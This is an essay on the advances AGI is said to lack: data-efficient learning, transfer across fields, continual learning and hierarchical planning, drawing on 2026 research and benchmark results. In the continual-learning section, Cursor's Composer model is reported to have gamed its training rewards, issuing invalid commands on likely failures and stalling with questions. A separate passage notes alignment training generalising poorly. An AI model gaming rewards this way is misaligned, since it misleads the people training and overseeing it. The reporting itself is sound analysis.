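The obvious approach, training a bigger network on the same text repeatedly, helps at first, but eventually the network memorises the text and gets worse at predicting anything new. One of two remedies Kim and colleagues found was to pull the weights towards zero much harder during training, which discourages memorising. For their largest models, the best strength for this pull was about 30 times the usual one.

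The other was to train several networks separately and average their predictions, because each one learns somewhat different patterns. Averaging five networks was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the ordinary method. The 5.17 in the earlier example is an estimate for an unlimited number of networks, each of unlimited size. A company wouldn't have to run all those networks for its customers, because a single small model trained partly on text generated by a group of eight kept 83% of the group's advantage.

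Kim and colleagues got a bigger gain by giving an existing model extra training in mathematics. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text slightly outscored one trained in the standard way on all 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. About half of the rise in test scores came from better settings and repeated passes over the data, and the rest came from averaging the copies.

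*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains in training from scratch, using only 100 million tokens, slightly less than a childhood's worth of words. The method trains a network until it settles on a solution, saves a copy, then pushes the network away from that solution and trains it until it settles on another. Each new copy learns partly from the one before it, and a final step sets the weight given to each copy's predictions. After 960 passes through the text, the method was 12.9 times as data-efficient as a standard one measured by loss, and 16 times measured by simple science and common-sense questions.

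Most of that gain was already available, since a well-tuned group of ordinary networks reached a factor of about 10. The returns were also falling, as going from 256 passes to 960 raised the factor only from 12 to 12.9.

On a logarithmic scale, a 13-fold gain closes only about a quarter of a 15,000-fold gap. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens. Full-sized models train on at least ten thousand times as much text, and the gain may shrink at that scale. Kim and colleagues' curves suggest that it would persist with more data. However, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) studied repetition and paraphrasing in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, and found that computing power becomes a worse substitute for data as models and datasets grow. Nobody has published a test of either prediction at the scale of the leading models.

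### When the text runs out

The standard recipe for training a language model increases its size and its data together. The computing required is roughly proportional to their product, so developers with four times the computing power would use twice the text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold a year, while the amount of web text grows by 3%. At those rates, developers would want 32 times as much text after five years, but only 16% more would be available.

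People write new text too slowly for AI developers to rely on it for large improvements. On the fitted curve, halving the part of the loss that more data can remove takes about 19 times as much text. At 3% a year, the web would take a century to grow that much.

Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a model learns almost as much from up to four passes through the same text as from new text, according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026). If demand doubles every year, four passes would postpone a shortage of text by two years. A 13-fold gain in data efficiency would postpone it by a little under four years, provided the gain held up in large models.

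Developers can also have a model write more training text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each web page in up to 32 ways. Training on the originals and the rewrites was 1.48 times as data-efficient as training on the originals alone. The figure rose to 1.8 when the model instead expanded each page into one long document, adding explanations of how each part led to the next. But the writing model had learned from an enormous amount of text, so it may have passed on knowledge that wasn't in the original pages. Kim and colleagues think this accounts for only part of the improvement.

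Simulated practice makes a bigger difference, because it can produce experience that nobody has written down. AlphaStar started with a fixed set of human games and got thousands of years of experience through simulation. The human games still helped, and a version that learned without them did far worse. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming works in a similar way. In these fields, a shortage of human examples matters much less than a shortage of computing power. But psychotherapy and business negotiations have neither a realistic simulator nor a reliable way to score the results.

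### Three replies to the critics

People who expect AGI soon often reply that models already learn quickly, just not during training. A user can describe the rules of an invented game in a prompt, add two or three examples, and get sensible moves. This is good evidence against the claim that AI always needs thousands of examples. But the ability seems to take a great deal of data to develop. The BabyLM organisers wanted to test their small models this way but found that learning from a prompt didn't emerge reliably with so little text. Charpentier and colleagues cite research showing that the necessary mechanisms form only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least nineteen times the language a child encounters growing up. What a model learns from a prompt also doesn't last, because its weights stay fixed.

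Another reply is that children don't start from nothing either. Evolution shaped their brains over hundreds of millions of years, which may be the human equivalent of pretraining. This is partly right, but evolution can't have stored much knowledge in our genes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. That is about the size of the BabyLM text collection, and most of the genome has nothing to do with language. Evolution probably gave us a good way of learning rather than a large stock of facts.

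This makes it fairer to compare a person learning a new skill with a trained model learning the same skill than with an untrained network. It doesn't help much in predicting when the singularity will arrive, because it leaves open how long engineers will need to find a learning method as good as the one evolution found.

The most practical reply is that a company has to train a model only once, whereas every human accountant has to go through school. If training takes 15,000 childhoods' worth of text and the company then runs a million copies, that works out to about ten weeks of childhood per copy. An AI could therefore need far more examples than a person and still be a cheap worker.

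Copying helps most with skills that are useful in many places, and less with knowledge that exists in only one office, such as which supplier always delivers late or why the old invoices use a different code. Each copy has to learn that on the job from a handful of examples, so the critics' point about fast learning still holds there.

### Learning to drive

AI has learned to drive, though it learns more slowly than people do. California requires drivers under 18 to complete 50 hours of supervised practice before they take the test. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver, or 180,000 times as far, and the company also trains its software in simulation.

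Newly licensed teenagers are not very good drivers, however, and Waymo's cars now seem to be safer than experienced drivers. Waymo's own analysis of those miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Someone who has driven 13,000 miles a year for twenty years has covered 260,000 miles, so the fleet has closer to a thousand times that person's experience. Waymo could succeed despite this inefficiency because all its cars share what the software learns.

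Bouchard objects that safety is only one part of driving well, since a parked car is perfectly safe. Waymo chooses where its cars drive, and its staff can help them remotely when they get stuck. Unusual situations still cause trouble. California barred the cars from freeways in November after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. Most teenagers would have known to stop without ever having practised for it.

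This is the kind of failure we would expect if the "frozen skills" argument is right. Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week, and once its engineers fix the problem, every car will have the fix. Slow learning has made automating driving very expensive and delayed it by years, but hasn't prevented it.

### Whether a singularity depends on it

Data efficiency matters a great deal if a singularity means that machines can do every job. Few occupations have as many customers as driving, and it would rarely be worth collecting millions of hours of experience to automate a job that a few thousand people do. Without the ability to learn from fewer examples, AI would probably take over large, repetitive occupations first and leave many small ones to people for decades.

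An intelligence explosion in software needs much less, because AI would only have to be good at one occupation, AI research. That work takes place on computers, where a model can try things and measure the results. The experiments can be expensive, so the AI would still need to choose them well. But it doesn't have to learn as fast as a child to make a better version of itself, and AI has already solved famous problems in mathematics without learning that fast. Data efficiency is therefore probably not necessary for this kind of singularity to begin.

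A breakthrough in data efficiency could still set off a singularity. If a person or an AI found a way of learning that was a thousand times more data-efficient, developers could apply it to the trillions of words they already have. The resulting system would learn as much from that text as today's methods could from a thousand times more. On the curve that Kim and colleagues fitted, a thousandfold gain would cut the removable part of the loss to about a fifth of its size. But their curve comes from small models and doesn't show what such a system could do.

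## Transfer across domains: whether skill in one field carries over to others

An AI can also get by with few examples if it already knows most of what a new job requires. An accountant who moves into auditing has much less to learn than a school leaver, because bookkeeping is useful in both jobs. Psychologists call this transfer. If AI transfers skills well, developers can train it on subjects with plenty of data and expect it to manage most of the others. Otherwise, they may have to automate the economy one occupation at a time.

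Near transfer happens between similar tasks, such as algebra and geometry problems, or two programming languages. Far transfer happens between tasks with little in common on the surface, such as chess and business strategy. Transfer can also be negative, as when a British driver in France looks the wrong way at a junction.

Having many skills is different from being able to gain new ones. A model trained on law, medicine and tax may do well in all three without anything it learned in one helping it with another. Yarrow Bouchard makes this distinction in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, arguing that a model which can do more because it has seen more data has only had more training. Outsiders rarely know what a company trained its model on, so they can't easily tell whether its range of skills shows an ability to gain new ones. The best evidence comes from experiments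 where researchers control the training, and from problems that nobody had solved before.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzle tests, proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills. By this definition, being good at chess doesn't in itself show intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough data or built-in knowledge. Chollet considers a system more intelligent if it needs less experience and prior knowledge to become good at a range of tasks, and if those tasks are less familiar to it.

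In the first two versions of his test, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 turn-based games without instructions. Players have to discover the goal and what the controls do.

ARC-AGI-3 also measures how efficiently a model learns each game. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a level is

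(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. At launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An overall score of 25% is therefore ambiguous. The model might have finished every level in twice the human number of moves, or it might have played a quarter of the levels perfectly and failed the rest.

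The best model at launch scored 0.37%. These are the best scores now, from ARC Prize's *Results* and, for the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Test | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5% | Several, including GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | GPT-6.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3, with the developer's own memory tools | 100% | GPT-6.2 Astra |
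| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 81.2% | Claude Fable 5.2 |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The developers' tools also preserve its earlier reasoning. Astra scores 70.3% without these tools, so a thirty-point difference in its score depends on memory.

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored under 8% on the simple games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model did far better when it could keep its reasoning and compress long histories. Its low score had looked like a failure to carry reasoning over from mathematics to games, but was partly due to forgetting the last few moves.

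Memory doesn't explain everything. In ARC Prize's results, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did only slightly better on the puzzles, at 83.9%, and scored 72.4% on the games. Although different test set-ups may account for some of that gap, skill at the puzzles is clearly a poor guide to skill at the games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an example of negative transfer from the spring, when models sometimes mistook an unfamiliar game for a familiar one and played by the wrong rules.

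By September, an AI could learn the games faster than most people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines.

Chollet's definition, though, also counts experience before the test, which the formula leaves out. Astra had read more than any person could in thousands of lifetimes, and it may have practised on similar games. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argued in January that AI reasoning still worked only where a model's knowledge covered the subject. ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as AGI because the games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

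Specialised training can also raise a benchmark score without producing much general ability. Faisal reports that a model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, scored 36% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. The model would be of little use for other tasks.

### One profession at a time

David Hugh-Jones, who writes the blog Wyclif's Dust, predicts in *Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025) "a slow grind where different domains of expertise are conquered one by one". Models became good at many things at once because the internet contains text about many things. He thinks that stage is ending. The next stage depends on reinforcement learning, which needs tasks with right and wrong answers, and these are scarce and expensive to create.

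Much of a job also consists of tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and can't easily write down. Hugh-Jones asks whether the unwritten skills of a good lawyer would help an AI become a good doctor, or whether a town planner's experience in Leeds would be enough for Bristol. If such skills usually don't transfer, AI will become competent only where developers have plenty of examples or can check answers automatically.

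But people don't transfer skills very well either. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), the psychologists Anders Ericsson and William Chase described how a student, Steve Faloon, practised remembering strings of digits until he could repeat 79 of them. When they gave him letters instead, he managed about six, like anyone else. A brilliant surgeon would also need years of training to become a competent structural engineer.

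An AI could therefore match human workers without far transfer, either by learning each new job as quickly as a person does or by having its developers teach it every job in advance. Hugh-Jones distinguishes AI that can reason and learn as well as a person from AI that can do every job, and suggests that the first could exist well before the second.

How long the one-by-one approach would take depends on how many occupations developers can work on at once. The US government's 2018 classification lists 867 detailed occupations. If each took two years and developers could handle ten at once, they would need about 173 years. With a hundred at once, they would need about 17. Many occupations also share tasks, such as scheduling and writing reports, which would shorten the work further. Poor transfer is a good reason to expect uneven progress, but the wait would last centuries only if money, data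 or developers were also in short supply.

### Training on mathematics alone

Mathematics is easy to check, so researchers can train a model on nothing else and see what improves. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, gave the same problems to copies of a medium-sized model, Qwen3-14B-Base. One copy learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another learned to imitate detailed solutions from a stronger model. Here are some of the scores, in per cent:

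| Test | Before | After reinforcement | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Both methods worked for mathematics, but imitation made the model worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in more than 20 other models.

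The paper measures transfer by dividing the average percentage gain on other reasoning tests by the average gain in mathematics, which gives about 80% for reinforcement learning. This figure overstates transfer because most of it comes from one planning test, on which the score rose sixfold from a very low start. Without that test, the figure falls to about 15%.

The results also vary from model to model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen and Google's Gemma on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

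Cheng and colleagues explain this by treating a model's answer as two steps, choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. Suppose that on a planning task an untrained model uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that only C works. It succeeds 20% of the time. If training on mathematics removes A, the model keeps its old preference between the other two, so it now chooses C

20 / (30 + 20) = 40%

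of the time. Its success rate has doubled, although it has learned nothing about planning. If the training removes C instead, its success rate falls to zero. On this account, whether mathematics helps with another task depends on whether the same strategies happen to work there, and on which ones the model preferred to begin with.

To see whether training changes strategies in this way, they compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But about 13% of the later answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the 16 earlier attempts at that question. Some of those strategies might have turned up in a larger sample, so this doesn't prove that training produced them.

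Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 problems from one of four fields at a time. The table gives the change in its scores, in percentage points:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
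| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training in any domain seemed to help with mathematics, but only training on logic problems helped much with logic. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's pretraining data included a lot of mathematics, so almost any further training brought out the ability. Logic puzzles were rarer in that data, so the model had less logical ability for further training to bring out.

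Some of these gains probably aren't improvements in reasoning. The science questions are multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would score 25%. The model started at around 10%, which means it often failed to give a usable answer, and it still scored below 20% after training on mathematics. Starting scores on the mathematics test, MATH-500, also vary widely between studies. Versions of the same small Qwen model started at about 40% in Yang's experiment, 72% in another and 13% in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026). In that last study, training on counterexamples to false theorems raised the score to 65%, but the model may have learned mostly how to finish an answer rather than a lot of mathematics.

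*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the study with the 72% start, gives a better idea of the real gain. It separated reasoning errors from formatting errors. Training on mathematics cut reasoning errors from 26.6% of answers to 19.6%, and training on ordinary conversation cut them to 20%. This kind of transfer is real, but smaller than a rise from 13% to 65%.

Training a model in one field can also weaken its skill in another. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score dropped from 38% to 25%. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), the largest models got worse at a logic puzzle as they trained on mathematics. Developers can avoid much of this loss by training on the subjects together. A model trained on mathematics, science and logic at the same time scored 80%, 40% and 95% in them,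 close to or better than the scores from training on each separately.

These models are small next to the leading ones, and they trained on thousands of problems instead of the enormous data mixtures that AI companies use. They show that a skill can spread beyond its own field, but not how far it would spread in a frontier model.

### Different fields, similar speeds

METR, whose measure of task length underlies many forecasts of short timelines, compared fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It used nine other benchmarks to estimate AI's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with 50% success. In programming, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models of mid-2025 had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. On tasks that required operating a computer through its screen, their time horizons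 were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast.

A gap of 40 to 100 times is between five and seven doublings, so at four months per doubling, AI's ability to use a screen would trail its ability to program by about two years. Many fields seem to be advancing together from different starting points, rather than one after another. Driving was an exception, with a doubling only every 20 months or so, judging by METR's figures for Tesla's system.

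Similar rates of progress don't prove that skills carry over from one field to another. Companies could be collecting data for each field separately, and more computing power would help with all of them. METR also had to use benchmarks with clear right answers, so the comparison is weak evidence about work such as negotiation or nursing.

Robots provide more direct evidence of transfer, because researchers can remove one source of training data and measure how performance changes. In *π0.5* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence trained a model to tidy kitchens and bedrooms. Only 2.4% of the examples in its first training stage came from mobile robots doing household jobs. The rest included data from other types of robot, other tasks, and pictures and text from the web. The robot could then attempt chores in homes it had never seen, and it did worse when trained without the data from other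 robots. With practice data from about a hundred homes, it did nearly as well in a new home as a version that had trained there.

An earlier project, *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), pooled data from 22 types of robot. For laboratories with little data of their own, a model trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the method each laboratory had developed for its own robot. These are cases of fairly near transfer, since most of the robots were gripping and moving objects. They still matter for estimates of when the singularity might arrive, because data from one robot is much more useful if it also helps to train the next.

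### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

Three sets of results in autumn 2026 refute Bouchard's claim that language models don't produce correct new ideas.

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Zvi reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 of these problems (about 9%). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch.

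On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can all be true together. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ combinations to try. Faster methods existed, but their running time still grew exponentially with the number of variables, and the hypothesis was that this would be true of any method. OpenAI's AI found one whose running time grows more slowly. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and wrote that a Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

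This is particularly hard to explain as imitation. Researchers had based many other results on the hypothesis, so the papers a model learned from mostly treated it as a reasonable assumption. A system that only reproduced the views in its training data would have kept assuming it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". They released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for a large family of related functions.

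None of these results could have been in the training data. But they don't establish far transfer, because mathematics and theoretical computer science are closely related and both depend on proof. AI companies had also trained their models heavily on problems with checkable answers. The autumn's results lend reasonable support to critics who predicted that AI would excel where a computer can check the answer, but not to those who predicted that it would never produce anything new.

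Automatic checking helps even after training is over. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

If a model produces 500 proofs and about five are correct, a checker can find a correct one and discard the rest. Without a checker, someone picking at random from 500 plausible answers would have only a 1% chance of being right. A model could therefore be as good at choosing a legal strategy as at finding proofs, yet be far less useful to a lawyer, who has no such checker, than to a mathematician.

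There is some reason to think the models' ability extends beyond work a computer can check. Only about 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with computer-checkable code, according to the Xena Project, which promotes such proofs. If mathematicians accept most of the others, that would show the model can write a long, reliable argument in ordinary language. That skill would be useful to a lawyer or historian, although lawyers and historians agree far less than mathematicians about what counts as a valid step.

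### Where no computer can check the answer

Yin and colleagues tested this kind of transfer directly. They trained copies of a small model for the same length of time on 5,000 prompts each. One copy solved mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another held ordinary conversations, which a separate AI scored after learning what people tend to prefer. These are the results, in per cent:

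| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics with a checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Conversation with an AI judge | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics improved the model's conversation only about half as much as training on conversation did. Training on a larger number of checkable problems didn't help. A model trained on 46 times as many, from many subjects, scored 30.3% on the conversation test. Training on conversation improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did.

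This is encouraging for automating work without clear right answers, since a learned judge can partly replace a checker. However, the conversation score depends on which reply another AI prefers. Such a judge can recognise a clear and friendly answer to a patient's question without knowing whether the treatment will work, which a hospital would need months or years to find out.

Open-ended research is a harder test. R&D World describes AI agents that had six days and a $3,000 budget to do it. They reviewed the literature, wrote code and ran experiments competently, but they couldn't tell which ideas were worth the effort. They kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and reviewers rejected their papers. According to Faisal, ARC Prize is developing a fourth test around this "invention gap", with problems that require new ideas, and plans to launch it in early 2027.

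Developers face the same difficulty when they try to give a model good values, because no program can check whether it will behave well in every situation. They have to hope that what it learns from a limited set of cases carries over to the rest. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that this sometimes works surprisingly well. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Giving advice is very different from resisting temptation, yet the training cut the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents explaining the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped.

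Training models on cases like those in the test improved their scores but made no difference in separate audits. The models had learned how to behave in that kind of case and little else, much as Huan's imitation-trained model learned mathematics at the expense of other skills. Teaching models the reasons for good behaviour seems to carry over better than training them on examples of it.

Kutasov's experiments show that wide transfer is possible with the right training, but Anthropic can't yet rely on it. Jack Lindsey, of the company's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If knowledge and reasoning spread to new fields more easily than good behaviour does, a model could become competent at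 a job before its developers know how it will act there.

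## Continual learning, planning and reliability: the other advances said to be missing

Current AI models lack continual learning, the ability to gain lasting knowledge and skills during use. Their weights stay fixed after release, so they don't improve on the job as a new employee does over a year by learning the customers, the software and which mistakes not to repeat. Critics also list planning, learning from video and reliability among the missing advances. If ordinary engineering is already solving these problems, they may delay AGI by only a few years, but if they require a new principle, nobody can predict when it will be discovered.

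### Why released models stop learning

Developers could let a model adjust its weights after every conversation, but malicious users could then teach it to be racist, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. Enough updates from well-meaning users would probably also make it forget its original training.

Updating a model also undoes the work of testing it, because the earlier results describe a model with different weights. After a company releases a model, other people measure its abilities, try to make it misbehave, build software around it and in some cases formally approve it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of letting a released model learn is losing these approvals, rather than paying for computing time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* likewise argues that once training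 and use become a single process, a model can drift from the version evaluators tested.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The main technical obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages older skills. A toy network with two weights shows how this happens. The network multiplies each weight by an input and adds the results. Both weights start at 1, so the network correctly gives 2 for the inputs (1, 1).

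Now suppose a developer trains it to answer 3 for the inputs (1, 0). Because the second input is zero, only the first weight affects the answer, and training raises it from 1 to 3. The network gets the new question right but now answers 4 to the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would have produced both correct answers, but the old question was no longer in the training data, so training left the second weight unchanged.

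Mixing old examples with the new ones prevents much of this damage. But it takes extra computing power, and a company adapting somebody else's model often doesn't have the original data.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured forgetting by teaching a small Qwen model 20 invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When they taught each fact with the same sentence in two formats, the model could answer only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts after the last lesson. With 24 varied examples for each fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46%.

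The way the model was taught an early fact made little difference to whether it retained that fact. In a separate test, the model learned one fact and then ten more. It correctly answered 8% or 9% of questions about the original fact if the later lessons were repetitive, and 44% to 48% if they were varied. Repetitive training seems to damage what the model already knows.

Even when the model no longer answered any question about a fact correctly, it usually still gave the original sentence a much higher probability than it had before learning the fact. Some knowledge that seems lost may therefore remain in the model, even though the model can no longer use it.

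*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to one part of the network, the final layer, which has a row of weights for every token the model can produce. Most developers train with an algorithm called Adam, which changes each weight by roughly

learning rate × *g* / (*s* + *ε*)

where *g* is the average of the recent gradients (the signals showing which way to move the weight), *s* is their typical size, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a token hardly ever appears in the new text, its gradients are tiny, but dividing by *s* turns them into full-sized steps. With *g* and *s* at 10⁻⁶ and *ε* at 10⁻⁸, the weight moves 99% of a full step. With *ε* at 10⁻⁴, it moves 1%.

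Raising *ε* for the final layer alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in models of up to 12 billion parameters, without making them worse at learning the new material. This takes one changed line of code, which is a good sign for people who think the problem needs only better engineering. But the leading models are much larger, and *CLaaS* (2026) cites research that found worse forgetting in bigger models. Even with O'Neill's best method, the model answered fewer than half of the questions about earlier facts after learning only 20, while a new employee has to learn thousands.

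### Notes in place of memory

For now, products mostly keep new knowledge outside the weights, in prompts and saved notes. Retrieval software searches a larger collection and adds to the prompt only the passages that look relevant. Keeping knowledge outside the weights works well for plain facts. When O'Neill and colleagues put the fact in the prompt instead of the weights, the original model got 91% of the questions right, although the marking was more lenient.

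AI companies have been improving these notes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a scheduled process called dreaming, which reviews an agent's past sessions for recurring mistakes and reorganises its notes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) announced an experimental feature that lets the model search its earlier messages and tool results for anything its notes left out.

The prompt has limited room, though. If it holds 500 pages and a job produces 50 pages of material a day, it is full after ten working days, and some material has to be removed. Retrieval helps only if something prompts the model to search. An agent scheduling a delivery won't search for complaints about a supplier unless something suggests that the supplier is unreliable. Some skills, such as riding a bicycle, are also hard to put into writing.

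Models can lose what they have learned even when it is stored as notes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of teaching a small Qwen model to use software tools, then answer financial questions, then answer biology questions. One method, GEPA, leaves the weights unchanged and rewrites the model's instructions after reviewing its mistakes. It raised the financial score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain vanished after the biology stage, apparently because the new instructions had crowded out the advice that helped with finance.

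The only method that finished all three stages with no score below its starting level did change the weights. It trained the model on new material while pulling its predictions towards those of its previous version. This protects old skills, but such methods had difficulty replacing outdated facts. When the researchers tested this with monthly changes to Wikipedia, reinforcement learning adapted best, although it was sensitive to errors in the rewards.

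A person who hears that a colleague has moved to another office updates that one belief and keeps the rest. None of the eight methods was good at both updating and keeping. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* is more hopeful. It argues that models already have enormous knowledge in their weights and an excellent memory of the current conversation, and only lack a way to move information from the conversation into the weights. That may be right, but most of the problem is choosing what to move.

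### Updating a model while people use it

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, already changes a released model's weights several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how it updates its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the weights. It then tests the new version for obvious faults and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so safety testing that took a month per version could not keep up.

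In a comparison with the old version, the new version of the AI made edits that stayed in users' code 2.3% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1%. The gains are small, but Cursor can repeat the process. The company had already used similar training for its autocomplete model, which handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its training. At one point the training system discarded any attempt in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

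Cursor's system shows that engineers can keep a model learning after release when many people give it similar feedback, but not that a model can learn from one accountant's correction and remember it next month. That would require learning from very little data without disturbing anything else, which no published method does well. Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* describes a new architecture, Hope, that can modify its own memory as it runs, and reports better results in language tests. If something like Hope works in a large model, continual learning will have needed a new principle after all, but researchers may have already found it.

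### Planning a task inside a task

A robot that plans hierarchically might break up the job of taking a parcel to reception like this:

- Collect the parcel
  - Find it on the shelf
  - Grip it and lift it
- Take the lift down
  - Call the lift
    - Raise the arm
    - Press the button
    - Lower the arm
  - Drive in when the doors open
  - Press the button for the ground floor
- Hand the parcel to the receptionist

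Breaking a task into subtasks makes it far easier to find a plan. Suppose the task takes 100 steps, with ten possible actions at each. There are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many to search. If the planner first chooses a sequence of ten subtasks, each from ten options, it has 10¹⁰ outlines to consider. It then has another 10¹⁰ sequences for each ten-step subtask, which makes 1.1 × 10¹¹ possibilities in all, few enough for a computer to search.

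The saving depends on being able to plan each subtask separately, which real tasks don't always allow. If the lift is out of order, pressing the button again won't help, so the robot has to find another route to deliver the parcel.

Language models can already do the upper levels. A roboticist told Scientific American that two or three years earlier, the models had been good at listing the steps for making tea. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* describes a model that breaks "take the elevator down" into steps like those above by itself. CaP-Agent0, the system built around that model, matched or beat human-written programs on four of seven robot tasks.

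The lowest levels of planning are harder. Anthropic found that its models mostly fail when they have to move a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a separate controller that can already handle the movement. Sceptics can fairly object that engineers supplied this hierarchy by deciding how to divide the work between the controller and the language model, and that thousands of web pages already describe how to make tea. Building a planner that could work out useful subtasks in an unfamiliar kind of work might require ideas that nobody has had yet.

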